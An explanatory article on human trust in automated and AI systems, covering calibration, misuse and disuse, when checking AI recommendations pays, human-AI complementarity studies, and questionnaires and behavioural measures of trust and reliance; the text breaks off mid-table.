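# Human trust in machines at work and on the road: when it supports cooperation, how it fails, and how to calibrate and measure it

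## What trust in a machine means

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems. The practical problem is that people often rely on a machine when they should not, and often refuse its help when it would work well. In the 1970s, the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might govern how people deal with machines much as it governs how they deal with each other. Researchers have since studied trust in autopilots, ship navigation, factory controllers and car navigation aids. The same questions now arise with AI systems that give advice at work and cars that do some or all of the driving.

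An AI system at an insurance company might compare the photographs in a storm damage claim with the repair bill and recommend payment in full. The clerk handling the claim can accept the recommendation or spend twenty minutes checking the file herself. Accepting it saves her that time, but if the system is wrong, the company pays money it does not owe and she has to answer for it.

Suppose a driver reaches a stretch of road where parked vans leave room for only one car. A driverless car is coming the other way with a passenger in the back. The driver can pull in and wait, or keep going and count on the other car to brake.

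The claims system's output is meant to help the clerk do her job. Her difficulty is that she cannot tell whether this particular recommendation is good enough to use. The driverless car serves its passenger, while the other driver gains nothing from its trip, which goes smoothly only if people like him sometimes give way. He may know exactly what the car will do and still have to decide whether to let it through.

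Research on trust has mostly dealt with cases like the clerk's. The National Academies' *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022), which advises on research into human-AI teams, notes that most of the literature assumes a shared goal. It separates coordination, which is about the timing of joint decisions, from cooperation, which requires people to align goals that differ. The narrow road involves both, because neither side wants a collision and each would rather go first. Goals can be shared or differ both at work and on the road. A rostering system that asks a nurse to give up a free weekend serves the hospital, while a car's cruise control serves the driver.

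On the road, a person's position depends partly on how much of the driving the car does. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A Level 2 car, or partly automated car, steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the driver may look away under set conditions but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car, or driverless car, needs no human driver within a defined area or set of conditions. Someone at the wheel of a Level 2 car is in the clerk's position, with a machine that serves them and needs checking, unlike someone who encounters a Level 4 car from outside.

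### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The most widely used definition comes from Lee and See's review of the field, *Trust in automation* (2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The clerk would not need to trust a recommendation if she could see at a glance whether it was correct, and she would have no reason to care if a wrong payment cost nobody anything. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) still starts from this definition.

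Trustworthiness is how well the machine actually does what the person depends on it for. Reliance is what the person does, such as switching the machine on or following its output. Lee and See argue at some length for keeping trust, as an attitude, separate from reliance, as a behaviour. Tielman and colleagues misread them by listing them among those who allow trust to be a behaviour.

Their argument is based on a framework by the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. The clerk believes that the system has been right on nearly every claim she has checked (belief). She feels comfortable depending on it (attitude), and this attitude is her trust. She plans to accept its recommendations on small claims (intention), and this morning she accepts one (behaviour).

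Workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the machine and people's confidence in their own skill also affect whether someone who trusts a machine intends to rely on it. Lee and See cite a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were surer of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Time pressure and mistakes in setting up the machine affect whether people then act as they intended.

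A person can therefore trust a machine and not use it. An operator may intend to engage an automatic controller but run out of time, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on a machine without trusting it. In the 1980s Shoshana Zuboff, a professor at Harvard Business School, interviewed workers at pulp and paper mills that were moving to computer control. In *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a review of Zuboff's book for The Christian Science Monitor, Merle Rubin noted that the change left some of them dependent on a machine they did not trust. They had lost the old way of doing the job. Reliance without trust can also be sensible. The National Academies committee pointed out that a person may do well to use an AI system that performs a task worse than they would, if this frees them for something more important.

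For this reason, how often people use a machine is weak evidence of how much they trust it, and researchers measure the attitude separately, usually with questionnaires.

Lee and See's definition only partly fits the driver on the narrow road. He wants to get through unharmed, and if he pushes on he depends on the driverless car to brake, so he can trust it to do that. But the agent in the definition acts on behalf of the person who trusts it, and this car is making its trip for somebody else. More trust could also make the driver less cooperative. The clerk and her system get the work done together when she relies on it, but a driver who relies on the car to stop takes the road for himself, a pattern that researchers have also studied with economic games.

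### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose.

Performance is what the machine does and has done, including its reliability, predictability and ability at the task. The clerk learns about it by checking recommendations and seeing how they turn out.

Process is how the machine works and whether its method suits the situation. Suppose the clerk learns that the system compares each bill with average repair prices in the region. She can then work out that this method suits an ordinary roof but not a medieval church, even before the system has made a mistake on a church.

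Purpose is why people built the machine and whether the present use falls within what they intended. For example, a system built for storm damage may still give confident answers about a fire. In trust between people, the corresponding ground is benevolence, the belief that the other person means well. Lee and See acknowledge that a machine has no intentions of its own, but argue that it embodies those of its designers.

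Trust between people often begins with performance and only later comes to include faith in the other's motives. With machines, the order can be reversed. Lee and See describe an experiment by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray in which operators trusted the automation highly before seeing how it performed, because they had read a description of its purpose. Similarly, a driver who has never encountered a driverless car may feel sure that it will brake simply because he knows its makers designed it to avoid collisions.

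Trust that rests on only one ground tends to be fragile. People can also doubt a machine's purpose even when it performs well. The National Academies committee expected this to happen with some AI systems, because they act on a wider range of information than the person can see and so appear to pursue a different goal.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Increasing trust is an improvement only when people trust a machine too little. Lee and See describe the match between trust and capability in three ways. The examples below measure trust as the number of successes a person expects in 100 cases. This is a simplification, because trust is an attitude and involves more than predicting success.

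*Calibration* is how closely a person's trust matches the machine's actual capability. Suppose the claims system is right on 90 claims in 100. A clerk who expects about 90 has calibrated trust. One who expects 99 overtrusts the system, and one who expects 60 distrusts it. Distrust here means trust that is too low for the machine's capability, but some researchers use the word for an active belief that the other party may work against one's interests.

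*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the clerk uses two systems, one right on 95 claims in 100 and the other on 50, but expects 75 correct from the better one and 70 from the worse. The systems differ by 45 points in capability, but her trust in them differs by only 5. She would accept far too much from the worse system, and a calibration check that pooled the two would miss the problem because her average expectation equals their average capability, 72.5.

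*Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. Functional specificity concerns the part. Suppose the system reads the totals on repair bills correctly 98 times in 100 but judges photographs correctly only 70 times in 100. A clerk who expects 84 correct answers in 100 from both will waste effort rechecking totals and let bad photograph judgements through.

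The second kind, temporal specificity, is how quickly trust follows changes in the machine's capability. In Lee and Neville Moray's experiments, a first-order differential equation described how operators' trust changed. Its simplest form is dT/dt = (T* − T)/τ, where T is current trust, T* is the level that the machine's present performance supports, and τ is a time constant. If a fault lowers T* from 90 to 50 and τ is ten minutes, trust is still about 65 after ten minutes and 52 after thirty. During that lag the operator overtrusts the machine. The time-series model accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in how operators relied on the automation.

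Reliance also affects trust. An operator who leaves a controller switched off sees little of what it can do, and so has no reason to revise a low opinion of it. Two people who start with slightly different levels of trust can therefore end up working very differently, one running everything automatically and the other by hand.

### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the two resulting failures their usual names, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would help, often because of false alarms. The corresponding terms for a single decision are over-reliance, which means following the machine when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which means rejecting it when it is right.

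The standard example of misuse is the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. On June 10, 1995, while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the error to the GPS antenna cable, which came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, an estimate of position from speed and compass heading that does not account for wind or current. It chirped for one second and showed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small display. No one noticed, and the autopilot kept steering by the false position.

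The officers relied on an alarm that sounded when the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. With the receiver in dead reckoning, both positions came from the same speed and compass data, so they agreed and the alarm did not sound. The officers also plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver. The second officer did not check the GPS against Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system that showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. He did not see a buoy he expected but told the master that he had, and he took no action when lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead.

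The error went unnoticed for more than 34 hours by the NTSB's count (Lee and See give 24). The investigators thought that three and a half years of reliable service might have persuaded the officers that they no longer needed a second source. The officers' general opinion of the GPS was well founded, but their trust lacked temporal specificity because it reflected the receiver's long record and not its condition on that voyage.

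The NTSB blamed the design of the bridge system and the cruise line's training as well as the officers. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the company, the board noted that the owner had bought none of the training that the autopilot's manufacturer offered. This comes close to what Parasuraman and Riley call automation abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with it. Such abuse can lead to misuse and disuse by operators.

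Some operators in the mills Zuboff studied rejected the automated controllers, an example of disuse that lost the mills part of the benefit. These operators had judged a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and the computer had removed that evidence. One told Zuboff that he felt uncomfortable away from the familiar sights and smells. Rubin describes other workers who relied on the computer so completely that they could not recognise a problem on the mill floor unless it showed up on their screens.

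Better calibration would not prevent every case of misuse or disuse of automation. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* divides the causes into recognition errors, where operators do not realise they can choose between automatic and manual control; appraisal errors, where they misjudge how well each would work; and action errors, where they knowingly pick the worse option. Accurate trust corrects appraisal errors. An operator who knows that a boiler's automatic controller does better but still runs the boiler by hand has some other reason, and more information about the controller's reliability is unlikely to change that decision.

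## Working out how much reliance a task warrants

Whether the insurance clerk should accept a recommendation or spend twenty minutes checking the file depends on how often the claims system is right and how well she checks. Her skill matters because she can mistakenly reject a correct recommendation.

### When checking pays

Let p be the chance that a recommendation is right. When the clerk checks, she corrects a share d of the system's errors and overturns a share f of its right answers. An error costs L and a check costs c.

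If she accepts every recommendation, her expected loss per claim is (1 − p)L. If she checks every one, some of the system's errors still get through, which costs (1 − p)(1 − d)L. Her own mistaken corrections cost pfL, and the checking costs c. Checking pays when these three together come to less than (1 − p)L, which simplifies to:

[(1 − p)d − pf]L > c

The bracket is the change in the share of right decisions. Suppose p = 0.95 and d = 0.6. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong, and the clerk catches 30 of them. If f = 0.05, she also overturns 47.5 of the 950 right ones. The bracket is then 0.03 − 0.0475 = −0.0175, so checking does harm even if it is free. If f = 0.01, she overturns only 9.5 right ones, and the bracket is 0.0205. Checking is then worthwhile if it costs less than about 2% of what an average error costs, or $41 for an average error of $2,000.

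Solving the condition for p gives p < (d − c/L)/(d + f). With c = 0 and d = 0.6, the cut-off is about 0.92 when f is 0.05 and 0.98 when f is 0.01. If the machine improves past the cut-off and the checker does not improve, checking does more harm than good.

The value of p has to match the type of case. The system reads repair totals correctly 98 times in 100 but judges photographs correctly only 70 times in 100. With d = 0.6 and f = 0.05, the bracket is −0.037 for totals and 0.145 for photographs, so the clerk should check the photographs but not the totals. If she used the average accuracy of 84 in 100, the bracket would be 0.054 and she would check both.

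The rule assumes that the clerk knows p, d and f at least roughly, and that they will be the same for the next claim as for past ones. It also assumes that every error costs the same. If the errors she introduces cost more than the ones she catches, each term needs its own L. The rule also leaves out what she learns from checking. A company that stopped checking totals would not notice if the system got worse at reading them, so it makes sense to check a random sample even when, by the rule, checking isn't worthwhile.

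Engineers have reasoned this way for some time. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* set out an expected-value criterion for whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. The criterion takes into account the misses and false alarms of each, the costs and benefits of their decisions, and how likely a failure is.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind experiment that provides real values for d and f. People recruited online and an AI system judged whether the same sentences, written by Google's Gemini models, were factually accurate. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time. People who saw the search results and quotations it had gathered, but not its verdict, were right on 64.0% of the sentences it got wrong and 79.3% of those it got right. This gives d = 0.64, f = 0.207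 and a bracket of about 0.128, so replacing the AI's verdicts with theirs raised accuracy from 60.5% to 73.3%. With the same d and f, the replacement would lower accuracy wherever the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. Over the full set of 1,918 sentences, the AI was right on 87.7%.

### Trust minus self-confidence

Operators rarely have such figures and go by how much they trust the machine and themselves. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments on this with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could run each of three controllers automatically or by hand, and they regularly rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Lee introduced faults during the experiments. He and Neville Moray published the central results in 1994.

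In the first experiment, a fault lowered trust over several trials instead of all at once. In the second, operators tended to use automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control otherwise. A time-series model that included trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias towards one mode explained most of the variance in their use of the controllers. A third experiment found the same pattern with different faults, and showed that the biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation. In the fourth, operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it.

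Later work supports the link. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found that people used automation more when they trusted it more and had less confidence in themselves, both in a simulated warehouse and in a task that involved identifying hostile ships. Making the warehouse task harder had no effect on use, but in the ship task use differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In a third experiment, how hard people felt they were working also influenced whether they used automation.

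Comparing trust with self-confidence makes sense when choosing between fully automatic and fully manual control, provided both are accurate. An operator who overrates her own skill will take over from a better machine even if she judges the machine correctly. The comparison is less useful for deciding whether to check the machine's work. Jain's raters, working without help, averaged 75.1% on the full set of sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI, so going by the averages would have meant leaving every sentence to the AI. But people did better than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was low.

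### When people and AI do better together

Complementarity means that a person and a machine together do better than either would alone. This is a stricter standard than helping the person. If a clerk working alone is right on 80 claims in 100, the system alone on 95, and the clerk with the system on 90, the system has helped her, but the company would have done better using the system alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used AI that predates today's generative systems. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but they did worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

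Results varied widely around that average. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. Decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, showed a loss of 0.27. Creation tasks such as writing showed a gain of 0.19, but this was based on only 34 results and could be due to chance.

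In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points worse than the AI alone. People who classified pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, 17 points better than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to overrule the AI. In over 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so this ability would matter a great deal.

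As AI systems get stronger, more tasks fall into the group where adding a person led to a loss. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of these results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to 0.20. The confidence intervals from 2024 and 2026 overlap, so this is poor evidence that teams have got worse, but the earlier pattern reappeared in an almost entirely new set of studies.

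The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 review included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to tell whether dividing the work helped. The new finding is only a correlation, since experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

Some of the losses may come from how researchers run these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and without ever learning whether they had been right. Only ten of the papers included conditions that gave people the correct answers afterwards. Results with this feedback averaged a gain of 0.12 over the better performer,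 and those without it averaged a loss of 0.17, although neither figure is clearly different from zero. When the AI explained its output, results averaged a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. No experiment directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. Still, people who never find out which of their corrections were mistaken seem unlikely to achieve good values of d and f.

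Another approach is to send people only the cases where they are likely to help. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used a majority vote of human raters for the remaining 280 sentences. Accuracy over the whole set was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for the human majority vote. When the raters could see the AI's evidence, accuracy reached 91.3%. So people and an AI can be more accurate together than either is alone, even when the AI is better than people overall.

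This worked because the AI's confidence predicted well where it would fail. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested how much this matters by giving people advice from AI systems that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more often people outperformed both the AI and their own unaided judgement.

Such sorting is limited by what the system can observe. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that a system can assign cases well only if it can identify where the person is better and where the machine is. It cannot do this if the person relies on information it cannot observe. If the clerk knows from a phone call that a builder has inflated his bill, nothing in the file will show that this claim should go to her.

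People may also get little help on the cases that do reach them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. One form of AI assistance raised human accuracy by 17.4 points on the 46 questions the AI had answered correctly. On the 76 it had got wrong, where human judgement was most needed, the gain was only 5.3 points and could have been due to chance.

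Part of the reason may be that people and machines often draw on the same evidence. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model a person who treats the AI's advice as independent when it is not. Suppose the clerk finds a claim plausible because of the contractor's estimate, and the system recommends payment for the same reason. If she treats the recommendation as a second opinion, she counts the estimate twice. In the model, advice helps when the value of its new information exceeds the harm from this mistake.

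The outcome then depends on how much the two sources overlap. With little overlap, even weak AI helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and only a stronger one improves them. With a lot of overlap, the best arrangement is always either the person alone or the AI alone. In all three cases, if the AI keeps improving but people don't get better at using it, the AI alone eventually performs best.

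That last condition may not hold, because people improve too. In a later round of the DeepMind experiment, when the raters had more practice, their average unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Splitting the sentences between people and AI was still more accurate than either alone, at 90.3%, but showing raters the AI's evidence no longer helped. An organisation will therefore need to measure p, d and f again as its staff and software change.

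### Relying too much and relying on the wrong cases

A team can underperform because the person follows the machine too often or too rarely, or because she follows it about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these two causes. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from her initial judgement. When the two agree, her choice doesn't show whether she relied on the AI.

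Suppose the clerk and the claims system disagree about whether to pay on 100 claims, so exactly one of them is right each time. The system is right on 48 of the 60 claims for ordinary houses and 10 of the 40 for old buildings. The clerk follows the system on 50 of the ordinary-house claims and 20 of the old-building claims, but within each group is no better than chance at picking the claims where the system is right.

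| Way of deciding | Follows system: ordinary houses | Follows system: old buildings | Expected right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the system | 60 | 40 | 58 |
| Best use of both | 60 | 0 | 78 |
| Best use of both when following the system 70 times | 60 | 10 | 73 |
| The clerk | 50 | 20 | 62 |

The first row is what Guo and colleagues call the rational baseline, the score of whichever party does better alone. The second is the rational benchmark, the best score anyone could get by choosing between the two judgements with the information available. The gap of 20 is the most that combining the two judgements can add.

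The clerk falls 16 short of the benchmark. She follows the system 70 times when 60 would be right, which would leave her 5 short even if she chose perfectly which 70 claims to follow it on. This is her reliance loss, a quarter of the possible gain. The other 11 are her discrimination loss, which comes from following the system on the wrong claims. A colleague who follows the system exactly 60 times, on 40 ordinary houses and 20 old buildings, has no reliance loss, but he gets only 56 right, fewer than if he had always accepted the recommendation.

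The distinction changes how to interpret some well-known experiments. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Together they did better than either alone, and the researchers thought over-reliance kept them from doing better still. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did rely on the AI too much, but that this lowered their scores only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust the AI less would have done little for them, but telling them which kinds of question it got wrong might have helped.

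In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human judgements. The benchmark was therefore barely above the baseline, and a failure to achieve complementarity there is weak evidence about how well people used the advice. Other measures include relative AI reliance, which is how often people switch to right advice, and relative self-reliance, which is how often they resist wrong advice.

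### Objections to calibration as the aim

All of these methods assume that someone can eventually say which answer was right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that many real decisions do not meet this condition. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures their head. The tool was right about the distance and the hiker was right to believe it, but waiting, turning back or asking someone with more experience might have been better.

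In their view, calibration assumes a known right answer, a stable standard to judge it by, and a fixed set of goals and options. But a conversation with an AI system can change what a person wants, and so change the standard. They borrow a distinction from decision theory between small worlds, where someone can list the possible states and outcomes, and large worlds, where nobody can. They argue that calibration belongs to small worlds, and that researchers who apply it to medicine or personal advice often have to turn a large-world problem into a small-world one before they can measure anything.

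Benk and Sokol argue that a better formal definition of appropriate reliance, such as the one from Guo and colleagues, is not enough, because that framework takes the goals and payoffs as given and so works only after someone has settled what the problem is. This seems correct, and it also applies to the checking rule, which needs a value for L and a meaning for "right".

But the objection mainly limits where calibration applies, and Benk and Sokol accept that it is useful for well-defined problems. Large decisions also contain smaller, well-defined ones. Whatever the hiker decides to care about, they need to know whether the tool's distances are accurate. The insurance company can test how well its system reads repair bills, even though no test will settle how generous the company should be to customers after a storm.

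Chiou and Lee (2023) object on different grounds in their review *Trusting Automation*. Lee co-wrote the 2004 review that made calibration a central aim of the field, but he and Chiou now argue that focusing on calibration neglects the relationship between people and increasingly capable machines, including how well they cooperate and how well the whole system copes with disruption. They want designers to support a continuing process of trusting by making automation responsive, so that people and machines can influence each other. They suggest that the ability to resolve conflicting goals may matter more than reliability for such systems.

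A nurse may get a request from her rostering system to give up a free weekend. She may judge accurately how well the system fills shifts and still refuse, because the roster benefits the hospital and leaves her worse off. Calibrating her trust better would not change that. She might agree if the system could take account of her reasons and offer her a different weekend off.

Accurate trust still matters when goals differ. If the nurse gives up this weekend in return for the next one, she needs to know whether the system will keep to the arrangement.

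## Measuring trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so measuring them may well give different results. To find out whether its clerks rely on the claims system as much as they should, an insurance company can ask them how they feel about it or look at what they do with its recommendations. The company also has to decide when to measure, which clerks to include, and what to compare the results with.

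### Questionnaires

Most researchers measure trust by asking people about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use a questionnaire. The most common one by far is a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. They grouped words that people link with trust in machines and drew 12 statements from the groups. People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system".

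Jian, Bisantz and Drury treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. Many researchers therefore reverse the ratings of the five negative statements and average all 12. Scharowski and colleagues tested this approach with 1,485 people in the United States. Each watched a video of an automated car and a video of a chatbot. One machine worked well and the other failed. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the failing chatbot gave false answers, for example that the sky is brown.

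A model that treated trust and distrust as two related attitudes fitted the ratings better than a model with a single attitude. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend scoring trust and distrust separately, although the two-attitude model missed one of the standards of fit they had set.

People with the same overall score can differ in how much they trust and distrust a system. One clerk might average 6 on the trust statements and 5 on the distrust statements because she finds the system impressive but suspects that it favours the company. A lukewarm colleague might average 4.5 and 2.9. Both score 4.75 overall. Distrust in this questionnaire means active suspicion, which can be well founded.

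The two attitudes may still be a product of the wording. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports four online studies of the same questionnaire. The answers again fell into two groups, but the researchers could not rule out that people respond differently to negative statements. They kept the single score because answers to all 12 statements were closely related. Both scores come from the same answers, so reporting both requires no extra data.

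Researchers often reword trust questionnaires, replacing "the system" with "the AI" or the name of a product, and few check whether the new version still measures the same thing.

Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (2019) has separate items on several grounds for trust. They cover how competent the system is, how well the person understands it, and what its makers intend (for example, "The developers are trustworthy"). The answers could help a company find out why its clerks distrust a system. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), an expert review of how Körber developed the questionnaire, notes that he added two items after finishing the analysis, so the published tests of reliability and validity don't cover them.

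Researchers have also written questionnaires specifically for AI. *Development and validation of the Trust in AI Scale (TAIS)* describes one that covers ability, integrity, transparency, unbiasedness, vigilance and global trust. Its developers tested 57 initial statements on 883 people. The resulting scale has 30 statements, too many for someone to answer repeatedly during a shift.

Trust lags behind changes in the machine's performance, so a questionnaire at the end of a shift can miss a period of overtrust after a fault. The 2025 studies tested a short form of the Jian questionnaire for repeated use. Its three statements cover whether people feel confident in the assistant, consider it reliable and think they can trust it. Like the full version, the short form detected differences between good and bad systems.

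Scores on both versions also predicted whether people intended to follow the system. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because participants only read descriptions of imaginary systems and said what they would do. Someone who has just agreed that she can trust an assistant is likely to agree that she would follow its recommendation.

### Why a high score cannot show calibration

Suppose two clerks both average 6 out of 7 on the trust statements. One clerk's system is right on 95 claims in 100, and the other's is right on 60. The clerk with the weaker system probably overtrusts it, but the scores don't show this.

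For this reason, the survey *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) excludes studies that measured trust without establishing how capable the system was, such as those that only compared people's trust with and without explanations from the system.

A trust rating of 6 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy, so researchers can't tell whether trust is well calibrated by comparing the rating with the system's accuracy. They can instead vary the machine's capability and check whether trust changes with it, or ask people for a judgement in the same units as performance, such as how many of the next 100 recommendations they expect to be right.

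Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings of an AI system and the system's actual performance. In their study, 418 people in the UK each saw 15 predictions from a system that looks for skin cancer in photographs. For each prediction, they used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how much they trusted it, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The performance measures included the system's accuracy on the cases each person had seen.

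Some participants had learned beforehand that small changes to a photograph, such as blurring, could greatly change the prediction. Their case-by-case ratings differed from those of people who had received little information, but their overall scores on the Trust in AI Scale did not once the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants. A general questionnaire can therefore miss effects that appear when people judge particular outputs.

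The three slider ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. People may have treated all three as estimates of accuracy. If so, it is more reasonable to compare the ratings with accuracy, but they may be poor measures of trust as an attitude.

Measuring calibration as the distance between trust ratings and an AI's performance can also mislead. In a study by Ventura and colleagues, participants saw one of five sets of cases, and the AI performed better on some sets than on others. Which set they saw explained 6.4% of the variance in trust ratings, but on average 30.6% of the variance in that distance. The researchers concluded that participants seemed to notice how well the AI was doing.

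The set of cases people see can affect the distance between their ratings and the AI's accuracy, even if they don't notice how accurate it is. If everyone gave a rating of 70 whatever they saw, people whose set the AI got 70% right would look perfectly calibrated, and people whose set it got 50% right would be 20 points out. The set would then explain all of the variance in distance, though nobody had noticed any difference in accuracy. A study that uses distances should therefore also report ratings and performance separately.

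### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest behavioural measure is agreement, the share of final decisions that match the machine's output. A company can calculate it from its records, but agreement is weak evidence of reliance. Suppose a claims system is right on 95% of claims and a clerk working alone is right on 80%. If their errors are unrelated and the only choice is whether to pay, they will agree on 77% of claims even if she never looks at the system's recommendations.

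The switch fraction is more informative. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, define it as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. It shows that the advice influenced people, but not whether the advice was right.

When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

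If the clerk first estimates a repair at $8,000, the system suggests $10,000, and she settles on $9,500, the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The measure is undefined if the advice matches her first estimate. It also can't show whether the weight was appropriate, since 0.75 is too high if the suggestion is bad.

In partly automated cars, researchers look for signs of how closely the driver supervises the car, since the driver gets no advice to accept or reject. Cameras can record how often the driver looks at the road, as a share of driving time, and how long each glance away lasts. Sensors in the steering wheel can detect whether the driver's hands are on it. Researchers can also measure takeover time, which runs from a warning, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver steers or brakes.

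Gaze, hands on the wheel and takeover time are all indirect measures of reliance. A driver can look at the road while thinking about something else, and the sensor may detect a hand that is only resting on the wheel. A fast takeover can end in a swerve, so researchers also need to record how well the driver handled the car afterwards. These measures are even weaker evidence of trust, because a driver who watches the road throughout may trust the car completely and be following the rules.

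Researchers can therefore ask drivers about trust as well, for example with the six-item Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving. Scharowski and colleagues used it for their car videos and a similar scale for the chatbots. Together, scores on the two scales correlated at 0.85 with those on the trust statements of the Jian questionnaire.

It is also hard to tell whether a takeover on a real road was necessary, because once the driver has braked, nobody can observe whether the car would have stopped by itself. In a simulator, researchers can decide in advance when the automation will fail, so they can count both missed failures and unnecessary takeovers.

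### Deciding before and after the advice

Researchers need to know what a person would have decided alone to tell whether they followed the system or merely agreed with it. In the two-step protocol, the person decides, sees the system's advice and then decides again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 used this kind of protocol.

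Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define two measures of appropriate reliance. *Relative AI reliance* is how often a person who is first wrong switches to the right answer when the AI is right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often a person who is first right keeps that answer when the AI is wrong. Like Guo and colleagues' definition of reliance, both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start.

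Suppose a clerk makes 200 decisions about whether to pay a claim:

| Her first decision | System's advice | Decisions | What she does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 50 | Switches on 35 | 35 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Keeps her answer on 8 | 8 |
| Right | Right | 120 | Changes nothing | 120 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Changes nothing | 0 |

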